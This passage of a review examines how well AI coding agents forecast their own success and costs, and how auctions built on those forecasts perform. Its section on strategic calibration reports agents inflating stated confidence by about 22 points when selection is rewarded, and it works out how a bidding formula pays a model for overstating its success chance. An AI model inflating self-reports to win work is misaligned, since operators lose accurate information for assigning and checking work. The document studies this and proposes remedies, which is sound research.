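The ranking score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen issue the agent solved had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one it failed to solve, so guessing scores 0.5. With only 100 issues, the 95% confidence intervals for all three scores are wide. GPT's runs from 0.50 to 0.75 and Claude's from 0.49 to 0.78, so either model might have done little better than guessing.

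Overconfidence of this size would lower bids considerably. If an attempt costs $6 and the buyer pays only for a fix, an agent with a 35% chance of success must be paid $17.14 per fix to break even on average. If it estimates its chance at 70%, it bids $8.57. If it also estimates the cost at $3, it bids $4.29, a quarter of the break-even price.

Comparing forecasts from different companies' models would not have exposed the problem. For 87% of issues, all three models agreed on whether the attempt was more likely to succeed or fail, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

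Showing the models a finished patch didn't improve their forecasts either. Their ranking scores were 0.51–0.58 when they reviewed the patch, slightly below their scores before the work, though the differences could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the issue. In one case, the model forecast a 45% chance of success before the work because the fix depended on a setting name it could not look up. The forecast rose to 82% after a review of the plausible-looking patch, but the patch failed.

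*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) examined how models' forecasts of their own success affect their decisions. Models were offered a series of nine contracts for short programming tasks, of which they could solve about half. A model that accepted a contract gained $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn about nothing on average, while one that predicted its successes perfectly would earn about 50 cents per contract offered.

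The models' choices were roughly rational given the probabilities of success they stated, but those probabilities were too high. GPT-4.1 kept accepting most contracts despite its failures and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 made more money, mainly because it began turning down more contracts. Its ability to tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones did not improve.

Barkan and colleagues also asked ten models to re-estimate their chance of success after every action on SWE-bench Verified. Only four were significantly better at ranking issues by how likely they were to solve them after submitting their work than after the first step, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Reasoning models did no better than the others. On the short tasks, newer Claude models made better forecasts than older ones, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend.

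Most of these models are now several releases old. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) reports forecasts by newer open models on two benchmarks of command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. Such unequal overestimates would hide differences between bidders. If a large model succeeded 60% of the time and a small one 30%, overestimates of 13 and 38 points would make them look almost equal, at 73% and 68%.

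### Bias, random error and poor ranking

Forecasts can be wrong in several ways, some much harder to fix than others. Bias is a consistent tendency to forecast too high or too low. Random error varies unpredictably between forecasts. Poor ranking means the forecasts don't separate issues that take few tokens from those that take many, or likely successes from likely failures.

Suppose an agent's average costs for four issues are $4, $8, $12 and $16, and a rival would do any of them for $10. The work costs least, $32 in total, if the agent does the first two and the rival does the others. The table shows the total cost if the agent bids its forecasts unchanged, and if it first multiplies every forecast by the same best possible correction factor.

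| Agent's forecasts | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Issue 4 | Cost of the work | Cost after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | $4 | $8 | $12 | $16 | $32 | $32 |
| Biased | $2 | $4 | $6 | $8 | $40 | $32 |
| Random error | $9 | $3 | $7 | $21 | $34 | $34 |
| Poor ranking | $8 | $12 | $12 | $8 | $40 | $40 |

The biased agent wins all four issues and loses money on them. Its token logs will soon show that jobs cost twice what it forecast, and it can easily fix the problem by doubling its future forecasts.

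A correction factor can't fix the random errors, because issue 1 would still look more expensive than issue 3. Averaging forecasts could reduce these errors, but halving the typical error would take four independent forecasts. Each Sonnet 4.5 forecast costs 32% as much as the task itself, so four would cost more than doing the task. Forecasts from the same model may also repeat the same mistakes, which averaging does not remove.

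Suppose an agent is poor at ranking issues by cost, so that the issues it forecast at $8 and those it forecast at $12 both cost $10 on average. Correcting its forecasts to match this record would give $10 for every issue, which is right on average but useless for deciding which agent should do which job. To rank the issues better, the agent needs new information about each one, and most of the evidence so far suggests that it gets this by starting the work.

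The same limit applies to forecasts of success. Kaddour and colleagues fitted a curve to correct GPT's success estimates for finished patches, which cut the average gap between stated and observed success rates from 42 percentage points to 1. But the curve kept the estimates in the same order, so the ranking score stayed at 0.58.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that Sol's running-time forecasts were about three times too high on average, for short and long tasks alike. If its errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, dividing every forecast by three would reduce its typical error from a factor of 3.8 to about 2.6. That would match Fable's typical error, but both models' forecasts would still be far from accurate.

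Even this limited correction could change which agent wins. Fable's time forecasts averaged about 1.3 times the actual times. Suppose two agents misjudged their costs by the same factors as Sol and Fable misjudged their times. The agent with Sol's error would bid $12 for a job it could do for $4, and would lose to the agent with Fable's error, which would need $8 and bid $10.40. Correcting both bids would give the job to the cheaper agent.

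A correction has to be specific to the model and the type of work. GPT-6 Astra, from the same developer as Sol, overestimated its time by a factor of only 1.4, so applying Sol's correction would have made Astra's forecasts much too low. When Ouyang and colleagues applied TokenCast to an unfamiliar type of task, its errors during the work were 31–47% larger than the agents' own. Adjusting TokenCast on 20 tasks of the new type made its errors 15–18% smaller than the agents'.

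## MarketBench: auctions built from agents' self-assessments

A forecasting error costs an agent's owner money when it changes which jobs the agent wins. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) measures this by asking six models to forecast their success and token use on 93 GitHub issues. It converts each pair of forecasts into the bid that would be best if the forecasts were right, then simulates what those bids would earn.

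### Why self-knowledge would help

Fradkin and Krishnan argue for an auction because agents may know something about an issue that the buyer doesn't. In their example, a fix is worth $10, and an attempt costs a cheap agent $1 and a more capable, expensive agent $4. Both agents can fix 40% of issues, only the cheap one can fix another 10%, only the expensive one can fix another 30%, and neither can fix the remaining 20%.

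| Who attempts each issue | Issues fixed | Average cost | Average surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the cheap agent | 50% | $1.00 | $4.00 |
| Always the expensive agent | 70% | $4.00 | $3.00 |
| Both agents at once | 80% | $5.00 | $3.00 |
| The cheapest agent that can fix it, if any | 80% | $1.70 | $6.30 |

An auction achieves the result in the last row if each agent knows in advance whether it will succeed, because agents then bid only on issues they can fix. Fradkin and Krishnan prove that an auction among such agents never does worse than the three fixed rules. If the agents instead know only their average success rates, and the buyer pays only for a fix, the cheap agent bids $2 on every issue and the expensive one bids $5.71. The cheap agent then always wins, and the surplus is $4, the same as without an auction.

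For an auction to be worthwhile, agents' self-assessments must add to what the buyer already knows, but they needn't be perfect. A buyer could test a handful of public models itself, but Fradkin and Krishnan argue that a public model's success on a particular issue is still hard to predict. Agents also differ in their scaffolds and in the context their operators supply.

### Forecasts from the issue text

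The issues came from SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks that SWE-bench describes as more self-contained bug fixes than those in the full benchmark. The prompt included the issue's title, full description and test commands, but no code from the repository. It told each model to "Estimate the probability that you could complete this task correctly in one attempt" and to forecast the total tokens for that attempt. Fradkin and Krishnan compared these estimates with runs in a scaffold that let the model edit files, run tests and revise its work.

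| Model | Pass rate | Average stated chance | Forecast tokens | Actual tokens | Brier skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 80.6% | 92.9% | 1,801 | 55,969 | −0.111 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.6% | 76.5% | 14,774 | 35,820 | +0.060 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 75.8% | 18,333 | 53,085 | +0.018 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 79.6% | 66.3% | 2,647 | 3,970 | −0.111 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.6% | 63.2% | 2,909 | 25,036 | −0.195 |
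| GPT-5-mini | 75.3% | 61.4% | 2,595 | 28,276 | −0.305 |

The models differed much more in confidence than in performance. Their pass rates ranged from 75% to 81%, while their average estimates of their own chance of passing ranged from 61% to 93%. With only 93 issues, the differences in pass rate could be random. Gemini was overconfident by 12 percentage points, and the three OpenAI models were underconfident by 13 to 17.

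Whether models overestimate or underestimate their success may depend on how hard the issues are. On SWE-bench Pro, Kaddour and colleagues found that the related GPT-5.2-Codex forecast a 70% success rate but achieved 35%. GPT-5.2 gave a similar average forecast here, 63%, but achieved 81%. A correction based on either benchmark would therefore have worsened the forecasts on the other.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of individual forecasts as the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Brier skill compares this score with that of a constant forecast, which uses the model's overall pass rate for every issue. Perfect forecasts have a skill of 1, and a negative skill means the model did worse than the constant forecast. Only the two Claude models did better than the constant forecast, by a small margin.

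Some of the poor scores come from bias alone. A Brier score equals the square of the average bias plus the variance of the errors, so the table shows what would happen if each model's forecasts all shifted by the same amount to make their average match its pass rate. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2-pro and Gemini would rise to a skill of about zero, no better than the constant forecast. Opus would reach 0.07. GPT-5-mini would still be at −0.20, because its forecasts varied a lot from issue to issue and that variation made them less accurate overall.

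Every model also forecast too few tokens. The typical forecast was probably about a fifth of actual use. The paper's appendix gives the median ratio of forecast to actual tokens as 0.1929, and a companion essay, *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)*, gives it as 0.2. The paper's main text gives 0.02, but this is probably the median for Gemini alone, which the essay also gives as 0.02. The table supports this reading, since Gemini's average forecast was about 3% of its actual use and the other models' were between 9% and 67%.

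All six models date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones. The issues and their fixes are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training, and pass rates on new issues could be lower.

### One bidder and a random price

Each simulated auction had only one bidder. Instead of a rival's bid, the simulation used a reserve price drawn uniformly at random between $0 and $1. The agent won if it bid below the reserve, and the reserve set its pay.

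For the agent, the random reserve is equivalent to the lowest rival bid in a second-price auction. The agent's bid determines only whether it wins, so its best bid is again its break-even price.

Economists call this the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method and use it to find out what people would pay for things. Segal-Halevi, Alkoby and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining Costly Unverifiable Valuations from a Single Agent*, use it to get an honest appraisal from the only expert available. The expert names a value for an object and must buy it if a secret random price is no higher than that value. A risk-neutral expert who knows the object's value should state it, and one who hasn't worked it out should state the expected value. With several bidders, the reserve acts as another bid. *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence between Dominant-Strategy and Bayesian Mechanisms* (2026) finds that a second-price auction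 with a random reserve gives a seller the highest guaranteed revenue in one setting where the seller has limited information about the bidders.

The range of possible prices affects what the auction can reveal. An agent that breaks even at $1.17 loses every MarketBench auction whether it bids $1.17 or $5, so it has no reason to bid honestly. Segal-Halevi and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving a small chance that the price falls anywhere in the range of possible values.

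The distribution of prices also affects how much effort an agent puts into its estimate. For the earlier agent whose cost is equally likely to be $4 or $16, inspecting the job first raises average profit by $3 if the price is always $10, but by only $0.90, from $2.50 to $3.40, if the price is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $20. Segal-Halevi and colleagues prove that a price almost always equal to the expected value gives the strongest incentive to investigate. A platform that wanted agents to open the files before bidding could set prices this way if it knew the expected cost.

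### From forecast to bid

A winning agent in MarketBench receives the reserve price *R* if it fixes the issue and pays a $2 penalty if it doesn't. It pays its token cost *k* either way. If it succeeds with probability *p*, its expected profit is

*pR* − 2(1 − *p*) − *k*

The break-even bid *b* is the value of *R* that makes this zero:

*b* = (*k* + 2(1 − *p*)) / *p*

Without the penalty, this would be the cost per success, *k*/*p*. The penalty makes the stated probability matter far more than the token forecast, as the table shows for an agent with free tokens.

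| Stated chance of success | Break-even bid | Auctions won |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $1.33 | 0% |
| 67% | $1.00 | 0% |
| 70% | $0.86 | 14% |
| 80% | $0.50 | 50% |
| 90% | $0.22 | 78% |
| 95% | $0.11 | 89% |

An agent that estimates its chance of success at below two-thirds cannot win, because its bid exceeds $1 before token costs. GPT-5.2's average estimate of 63.2% corresponds to a bid of $1.16 plus token costs. It won 5.4% of its auctions, all on issues where its estimate was well above its average. At its actual pass rate of 80.6%, it would have broken even at $0.48 plus token costs and won about half of its auctions.

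Gemini had the same pass rate and won 84.6% of the time. Its average stated chance of success, 92.9%, corresponds to a bid of only $0.15 plus token costs. GPT-5-mini was less confident on average than GPT-5.2 but won four times as often, at 21.6%. Its forecasts varied more, so a larger share of them were high enough to win.

The two-thirds threshold depends on the penalty and the price range. If reserves had gone up to $4, the threshold would have been one-third, and GPT-5.2 would have won about 70% of auctions with its average forecast. Fradkin and Krishnan do not report results for other price ranges, so the gap between 5.4% and 84.6% is specific to this set-up. Each model faced only the random price, so the win rates don't reflect direct competition between models.

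### Profits with and without full information

Fradkin and Krishnan drew 100 random prices for each model on each issue. The table gives the average profit per issue, counting lost auctions as zero. The full-information column shows what each model would have earned by bidding only on the issues it would fix.

| Model | Auctions won | Profit implied by its forecasts | Reported actual profit | Full-information profit |
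|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.2% | $0.077 | $0.080 | $0.260 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.3% | $0.062 | $0.064 | $0.288 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 84.6% | $0.353 | $0.303 | $0.391 |
| GPT-5-mini | 21.6% | $0.054 | $0.050 | $0.375 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.4% | $0.005 | $0.006 | $0.385 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 5.3% | $0.007 | $0.007 | $0.227 |

GPT-5.2 lost the most from its forecasts, earning $0.006 per issue instead of the $0.385 it would have earned with full information. If it had corrected its average confidence by forecasting its actual pass rate of 80.6% for every issue, it would have earned about $0.10 per issue, closing about a quarter of the gap. Earning the remaining $0.28 or so would have required predicting which issues it would fail.

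No real forecaster could recover all of that, because the full-information benchmark assumes the agent knows how a particular run will turn out. An agent may fix an issue on one run and fail on the next. If it fixes the issue on eight runs out of ten, the best forecast it can give is an 80% chance of success.

Gemini's reported profit of $0.303 is hard to reconcile with the other figures. With a bid of $0.15, it would win about 85% of auctions at an average price of $0.58. It fixed 80.6% of the issues, so each win would on average earn $0.46 from successes and lose $0.39 to penalties, leaving about $0.08 before token costs. Averaged over all auctions, that is about $0.07 per issue.

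This estimate relies on averages, and Gemini's bids varied from issue to issue. But to earn $0.303, Gemini would have had to succeed on about 92% of the jobs it won, so it would have had to lose most of the auctions for issues it was going to fail. A model that could do this would have a positive Brier skill. Gemini's was −0.111, slightly worse than it would have been if Gemini had stated 92.9% for every issue.

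One possible explanation is that the simulation calculated the penalty using Gemini's stated failure rate of 7% instead of its actual rate of 19%, which would give a profit of roughly $0.26 to $0.30. Neither the paper nor the companion essay mentions such a calculation, so the figure remains unexplained.

The reported profits also seem to be based on the tokens agents forecast rather than the tokens they used. The full-information figures imply token costs of about $0.015 per attempt for Gemini and $0.14 for Sonnet 4.5. The two models used almost the same number of tokens, but Sonnet forecast ten times as many as Gemini. Gemini used 31 times as many tokens as it forecast, so its attempts would have cost around $0.50 each. At that cost, it would have lost money on the jobs it won.

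Fradkin and Krishnan say Gemini earned the largest profit by bidding aggressively, despite its poor calibration. If the estimates above are right, the aggressive bidding did not pay. Replacing Gemini's $0.303 profit with $0.07 would also cut the six models' average profit from $0.085 to less than $0.05.

### Showing models their own record

Fradkin and Krishnan then tried to improve the forecasts by giving each model a short summary of its past results, called a self-knowledge card. For one issue from SymPy, a mathematics library, Claude Opus 4.5 received a card covering its results on the other 92 issues. Opus had fixed 81.5% of them, against an average forecast of 76.6%, and had typically used 2.4 times as many tokens as it forecast. The card also included Opus's record on 21 other SymPy issues and an instruction to start from this history and then adjust for the issue at hand.

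| Average across the six models | Without the card | With the card |
|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of success | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Pass rate | 79.0% | 79.0% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.1835 | 0.1693 |
| Brier skill | −0.107 | −0.022 |
| Calibration error | 0.1065 | 0.0616 |
| Median ratio of forecast to actual tokens | 0.19 | 0.25 |

Calibration error, the average gap between stated and observed success rates across groups of forecasts with similar confidence, fell by about two-fifths. Token forecasts improved only a little, even though the card showed each model how far off its earlier forecasts had been.

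The card seems to have corrected the models' average confidence without helping them tell easy issues from hard ones. Shifting each model's original forecasts to match its pass rate would have lowered the average Brier score to about 0.1694, almost exactly what the card achieved. A platform with the same records could make that correction itself. Even with the card, the forecasts did slightly worse overall than a constant forecast.

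Leaving the current issue out of the card may have put the models at a slight disadvantage. Opus fixed 75 of the 93 issues. Its card showed 74 out of 92 (80.4%) for each issue it fixed and 75 out of 92 (81.5%) for each issue it failed, so the success rate shown was slightly higher for the failures. The effect is larger for the repository records, where one result out of 21 shifts the rate by about five points.

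The better forecasts barely changed the auction results. Average profit fell from $0.085 to $0.082 per issue, and the gap to the full-information benchmark narrowed from $0.24 to $0.23. The benchmark also fell by about a cent, presumably because the card raised the token forecasts used to calculate it. *Agent, Know Thyself!* reports that wins moved from Gemini to the OpenAI models, and attributes the flat profits to a lack of information about individual issues.

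That explanation fits the Brier scores, but the profit comparison depends on the unexplained Gemini figure. If each model stated its own pass rate on every issue, GPT-5.2's profit would rise by about $0.09 and Gemini's would fall from the reported $0.303 to about $0.10. Gemini's drop would be more than twice GPT-5.2's gain, so it could hold down the average even if the card helped other models. If Gemini's profit was actually $0.07 before, the same change would have raised both models' profits. Fradkin and Krishnan report only averages for the auctions with the card, so its effect on each model's profit is unknown.

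### Computed bids and chosen bids

A program calculated each bid in these auctions by putting the model's forecasts into the break-even formula, and no model saw the payment rule. The results therefore measure how accurate the forecasts were and provide no evidence about how models behave strategically. An agent that chose its own bid could also make the mistakes seen in the sealed-bid experiments, such as shading its bid to protect a profit margin. Fradkin and Krishnan mention later competitive auctions in which prompt wording affected bids more than the payment rule affected allocation accuracy, but they give no figures. They also built a live system that routes issues among the six models using the models' own bids.

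Krishnan later let three models bid against each other on 15 handwritten tasks in coding, reasoning and writing syntheses. Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek* reports that this market scored 7.2 out of 10 on average and cost $1.34, while a strong model working alone got the same score for $1.69. The market did best on only one of the five coding tasks. Of 15 coding runs, it assigned nine to GPT-5.2 and two to Opus, and left four without a winner. Krishnan still considers the models poor judges of their own abilities and credits the market's results to having a second model try after the first one failed. With so few tasks, chance could explain the differences.

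An agent's chance of success also depends on how much it spends, which a single price doesn't show. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of fixing an issue if it spends $2 and an 80% chance if it spends $6. If the fix is worth $10, the smaller budget gives the higher expected surplus, $3 compared with $2. If the fix is worth $20, the larger budget does, with $10 compared with $8. Fradkin and Krishnan suggest that agents could eventually bid a schedule showing their chance of success at each budget, and the buyer could choose among the budgets. Agents would then have to forecast several probabilities for each issue, which may be difficult because these models were already unreliable at forecasting one.

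## Auctions that score agents' claims

When several agents bid on an issue, the lowest price may come from the agent least likely to fix it. Many other buyers face this problem and use a scoring auction, in which they publish a formula that combines each offer's price and quality into a score, and the best score wins. *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions* (Che, 1993) analyses scoring auctions for government contracts. *Properties of scoring auctions* (Asker and Cantillon, 2008) reports that by 2003, 38 US states were using one for large, urgent road projects. The states added a charge to each contractor's price for every day the work would take.

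### Promises a buyer can enforce

Suppose each hour's delay in fixing an issue costs the buyer $2. Agent A can fix it for $6 in five hours, and agent B can fix it for $9 in one hour. Including the delay, A's offer costs the buyer $16 and B's costs $11, so B should get the job. In a second-score auction, one of the formats Che studied, the winner must deliver a score equal to the runner-up's. B can therefore charge $14 for its one-hour fix, which brings the buyer's total to $16 and leaves B a $5 profit.

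B's own offer doesn't affect this target, so the second-price argument applies again. If B asked for $12, it would still win and receive $14. If it asked for $15, its total would be $17 and it would lose a profitable job. Asker and Cantillon show that the argument holds even when agents differ in several ways, such as their basic costs and the cost of working faster. As long as the price enters the formula linearly, only the largest surplus each agent can produce under the formula matters.

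The buyer has to stick to its scoring formula. In Che's model, the buyer does best with a formula that gives quality less weight than the buyer really places on it. Once the offers arrive, the buyer would be tempted to rank them by its true preferences instead.

The winner also has to deliver what it promised. A buyer can check whether a fix took the promised hour, but it can't verify a claimed 90% chance of success from a single attempt. Porter's mechanism is a second-score auction that uses expected surplus as the score. It avoids this problem by making the payment depend on the result.

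*Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to choosing a language model for each query. It also allows for a buyer whose test of success is sometimes wrong. A seller then does best to report its chance of passing the test, which may differ from its chance of doing the work correctly.

Suppose a fix is worth $100 and an attempt costs $10. One agent writes a correct patch 60% of the time, and another 20% of the time it writes a wrong patch that passes the tests. If it reports honestly, its score is 0.8 × $100 − $10 = $70. A rival writes a correct patch 70% of the time, and its wrong patches never pass. The rival scores $60 and loses, although its true surplus is $60 and the winner's is $50.

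Rivals' bids can also contain information about the issue, which weakens the guarantee. Chen, Xin and colleagues prove that an agent can gain at most $5 by misreporting its score on a $100 issue if knowing the best rival score would change its estimate of its own chance of success by at most five percentage points.

### A formula that rewards overstatement

MarketBench included a live experiment in which models submitted their own bids. Fradkin and Krishnan had the same six models compete for issues. Each model stated its chance of success, *p*, and an ask, the payment it wanted if it succeeded. The operator valued each fix at 90 internal credits and gave the issue to the model with the highest positive score:

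score = *p*(90 − ask) − (1 − *p*) × penalty − expected token cost

A model that succeeded would earn its ask, and one that failed would pay a penalty of *ρ* × 90 × (0.5 + *p*), which rose with the claimed probability *p*. Fradkin and Krishnan do not give *ρ*, so the following example assumes 0.5.

Suppose a model has a true success probability of 60%, an attempt uses 5 credits of tokens, and the best rival scores 10. The table shows approximately the highest ask at which the model can match or beat that rival.

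| Claimed chance | Ask | Penalty for failure | Model's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (honest) | 32 | 49.5 | −5.6 |
| 90% | 66 | 63 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 75 | 67.5 | 13.0 |

A model that reports its true probability of 60% can win only by bidding 32 credits or less, and at 32 credits its expected loss is 5.6. If it reports 90% and bids 66 credits, it wins with a score of 10.3 and has an expected profit of 9.4 credits. The operator loses from the exchange, because at the true probability the 66-credit bid would score −15.8, far below the rival's 10.

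The rising penalty is too weak to prevent this. Starting from an honest claim of 60%, each extra percentage point lets the model raise its ask by about 1.5 credits without lowering its score. It collects the extra payment 60% of the time, so it gains about 0.9 credits on average, while the higher penalty costs it about 0.2. No positive value of *ρ* would make the rule truthful, because a model that wins with an honest claim below 100% could earn more by slightly overstating its chance of success and raising its ask to match.

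The example charges the model for its tokens, but in the experiment the operator paid for them. Making the operator pay in the example would add 5 credits to each expected profit and leave the advantage of overstating unchanged. The operator also ran all six models, so no outside owner could gain from a false claim. The experiment therefore tested how well the operator could assign work using the models' claims, and it provides little evidence about how independent sellers would bid.

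### Whether models inflate their confidence

Language models inflate their claims when a higher claim gets them selected. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied groups of six agents competing for two places. The agents ran on two small Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. After each agent had produced its answer and an initial confidence, the researchers asked it to report its confidence again under different payoff rules.

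When the agents were rewarded for being selected, their stated confidence was on average 22 percentage points higher than when they were neutrally asked to report again. Among those eligible to cross the selection cutoff, 96% crossed it. Adding an accuracy reward based on the Brier score reduced the average increase to 7 points, but 52% still crossed the cutoff.

An accuracy reward fails to deter exaggeration near the cutoff because a small exaggeration costs an agent few credits and can still gain it the full value of being selected. Suppose selection is worth 10 credits and an agent loses 100*d*² credits in accuracy rewards for exaggerating by *d*. An exaggeration of 0.1 costs 1 credit, and the loss reaches 10 credits at about 0.32. An agent can therefore profit by exaggerating whenever its honest report is less than about 0.32 below the cutoff.

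Zhou, Zhang and colleagues propose a payment rule that cancels the benefit an agent gets from being selected, charges it for the value it displaces, as VCG does, and rewards accuracy based on audited results. Honest reporting is then the single best strategy for a risk-neutral agent. In a test where a tool gave agents the expected payoff of each possible report, the average gap between report and belief was 0.014, compared with 0.325 under the accuracy reward alone. A simpler rule that omitted only the displacement charge reduced the gap to 0.007.

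The remedy would be harder to use for coding jobs. The platform has to know exactly how much selection is worth to each agent, and an agent's owner may value a win for reasons the platform can't see, such as reputation. The platform must also audit a random sample of claims, including those of agents it didn't select. This costs little when every agent has already written its answer. In an auction for coding work, the losers haven't started, so auditing a losing claim means paying for another attempt. At $6 an attempt, auditing one losing bid in twenty would add an average of 30 cents per losing bid. The audited rewards would also have to be twenty times larger to make up for the bids the platform doesn't check.

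### Results on 50 issues

In MarketBench's live experiment, the models had less help than in the runs used for its calibration table. They submitted a single patch per attempt and could not run tests or revise their work. If the first attempt failed, a different model could make a second. Fradkin and Krishnan compared this market with several alternatives on the same 50 issues.

| How the operator chose the model | Issues fixed |
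|---|---|
| Market, first run | 29 |
| Market, rerun | 23 |
| Market with a calibration prior | 28 |
| Central router | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 for every attempt | 24 |

The first market run fixed five more issues than GPT-5.2 alone, which also had two attempts at each issue. But a rerun under nominally the same conditions fixed six fewer than the first, and one fewer than GPT-5.2. The six-issue gap between the two market runs is as large as any difference in the table.

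The issue-by-issue results are equally inconclusive. Both systems fixed 18 issues, the market alone fixed 11, GPT-5.2 alone fixed 6, and neither fixed 15. If the two systems were equally good, the 17 issues that only one system fixed would split at least this unevenly about a third of the time. If their true fix rates differed by ten percentage points and they disagreed on the same share of issues, an experiment would need about 260 issues to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

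The central router was a single call to GPT-5.2-pro, which read the issue descriptions and the models' identities, costs and reputations, then assigned the work without using bids. It produced 27 fixes, compared with 23 in the market rerun. Fradkin and Krishnan conclude that the market's earlier advantage came mainly from having several different models. This is plausible, but the two market runs average 26 fixes, which is so close to the router's 27 that the experiment can't show whether bids or a router choose better.

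The calibration prior, a stricter version of the self-knowledge card, instructed each model to start from its past pass rate, subtract any past overconfidence, and raise its claim only if the issue looked easier than average. The run with this prior fixed 28 issues, also within the noise. In the rerun without the prior, Gemini had bid aggressively, won often and performed poorly. The operator had the record needed to correct Gemini's claims, and could put that record in the prompt because it controlled the model. An outside seller could ignore such an instruction and would gain under the scoring formula by doing so.

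The software around the models made a larger difference. GPT-5.2 fixed 37 of the same issues in the stronger scaffold, 13 more than in the live experiment. In a separate run with another scaffold and twice the time, it fixed 35 but used 321 million tokens, compared with 5.8 million in the first market run.

### Correcting claims before ranking them

An operator can also correct a claim itself before using it. Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, take this approach in a system that breaks a question into steps and assigns each step to a language model. Each model states how confident it is that it can do the step. A calibrator then converts this number into an estimated success probability, *p̂*, using results on benchmark questions with known answers. Agora gives the step to the model with the highest score:

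score = *p̂*^γ − *β* × cost

The exponent *γ* lies between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make differences between high probabilities count for less. The cost is a number from 0 to 1 based on the model's price per token and its speed, and *β* determines how much cost matters. Suppose *γ* is 1, and one model has a *p̂* of 0.8 and a cost of 1, while another has a *p̂* of 0.7 and a cost of 0.2. When *β* is 0.001, the value used for the main results, the first model wins. When *β* is 0.5, the second wins with a score of 0.6 to the first's 0.3.

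The table compares the stronger of two models working alone with Agora's auction, before and after calibration.

| Benchmark | Stronger model alone | Auction, raw confidence | Auction, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| SPIQA (questions about scientific papers) | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
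| MathVision (visual mathematics) | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

The auction did worse than the stronger model alone on four of the five benchmarks when it used raw confidence. Calibration improved every result, but some of the gains are weaker evidence than they look. AIME has only 30 problems, so the improvement from 90.0% to 93.3% means one more problem solved. On MMLU-Pro, breaking the questions into steps raised the stronger model's score to 70.0% without any auction. Agora's score of 71.9% also relied on using the correct answers to update the calibrator during the test, and without them it scored 70.7%.

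SPIQA gives clearer evidence because its questions were already divided into steps, and one model was better at finding the relevant material while the other was better at reasoning about it. On SciCode, the benchmark closest to GitHub work, the calibrated auction did no better than the stronger model. Zhou, Leonardis and Feng attribute this to training the calibrator on competitive programming instead of scientific code.

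Models in Agora earn nothing by winning, so they have no financial reason to exaggerate. If Agora paid its winners, models could easily exploit a fixed calibrator. Suppose models that honestly reported 95% confidence had succeeded 80% of the time. A model that succeeds only half the time could then report 95% on every step, and the calibrator would give it a *p̂* of 0.8.

Agora can update its calibrator when unit tests or another checker show which answers were right. If it tracked each model separately, a model that always claims 95% but succeeds half the time would eventually have its estimate reduced to 50% and lose its advantage. But its constant claim would still give no information about which steps it will get right. The operator would have only the model's average success rate, which it could have calculated from its own records.

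### Judging plans instead of probabilities

A written plan gives a platform more to examine than a numerical bid does. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026), each agent bids by writing a short plan for the task. The platform calculates a cost and a value for each plan, then assigns the task to the agent whose plan has the lowest cost minus value.

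The cost is a weight multiplied by the model's token price and the length of its plan. Longer plans tended to lead to longer runs, but only loosely, with a rank correlation of 0.39. The value is a weighted sum of the plan's entropy and the grades, from 0 to 5, that it gets from each agent in the auction, including its author. Entropy measures how unpredictable the plan's wording was to the model that wrote it, and earlier research had linked it to more informative reasoning. Alazraki and colleagues chose the weights using a separate set of tasks.

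After choosing a provisional winner, the platform lets cheaper agents revise their plans. Each receives examples of winning and losing plans from earlier auctions for similar tasks, with the instruction to "write a winning plan". If a revised plan beats the provisional winner's, the agent that wrote it gets the job.

The agents were four Qwen3 models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. The coding test had 399 tasks, ranging from multiple-choice questions to hard LeetCode problems, and contained no GitHub issues.

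| Method | Coding tasks solved | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model alone | 58.4% | $0.36 |
| Auction without revised plans | 59.9% | $0.27 |
| Full auction | 61.1% | $0.27 |
| Full auction, no grades | 59.9% | $0.27 |
| Full auction, grades from rivals only | 58.8% | $0.26 |
| Full auction, each agent grades only itself | 48.7% | $0.07 |
| Perfect choice of agent for each task | 68.4% | $0.08 |

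The full auction solved about 11 more tasks than the largest model, at a 25% lower average price per token. The saving per task would differ from 25% if the chosen agents used more or fewer tokens than the largest model would have. Alazraki and colleagues found that larger agents did not consistently need fewer tokens on hard tasks. All four models are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the size of the gain may be different with those models.

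Agents' grades of their own plans were unreliable. When the platform used only those grades, it gave much more work to the small, cheap models, and the success rate fell by 12 percentage points. The agents had no money at stake, so the small models were probably overconfident rather than trying to win payment. Rivals' grades corrected much of this error. But if the agents had different owners, each would have a reason to give its rivals low grades, the same problem that Ramchurn and colleagues addressed in trust-based mechanisms.

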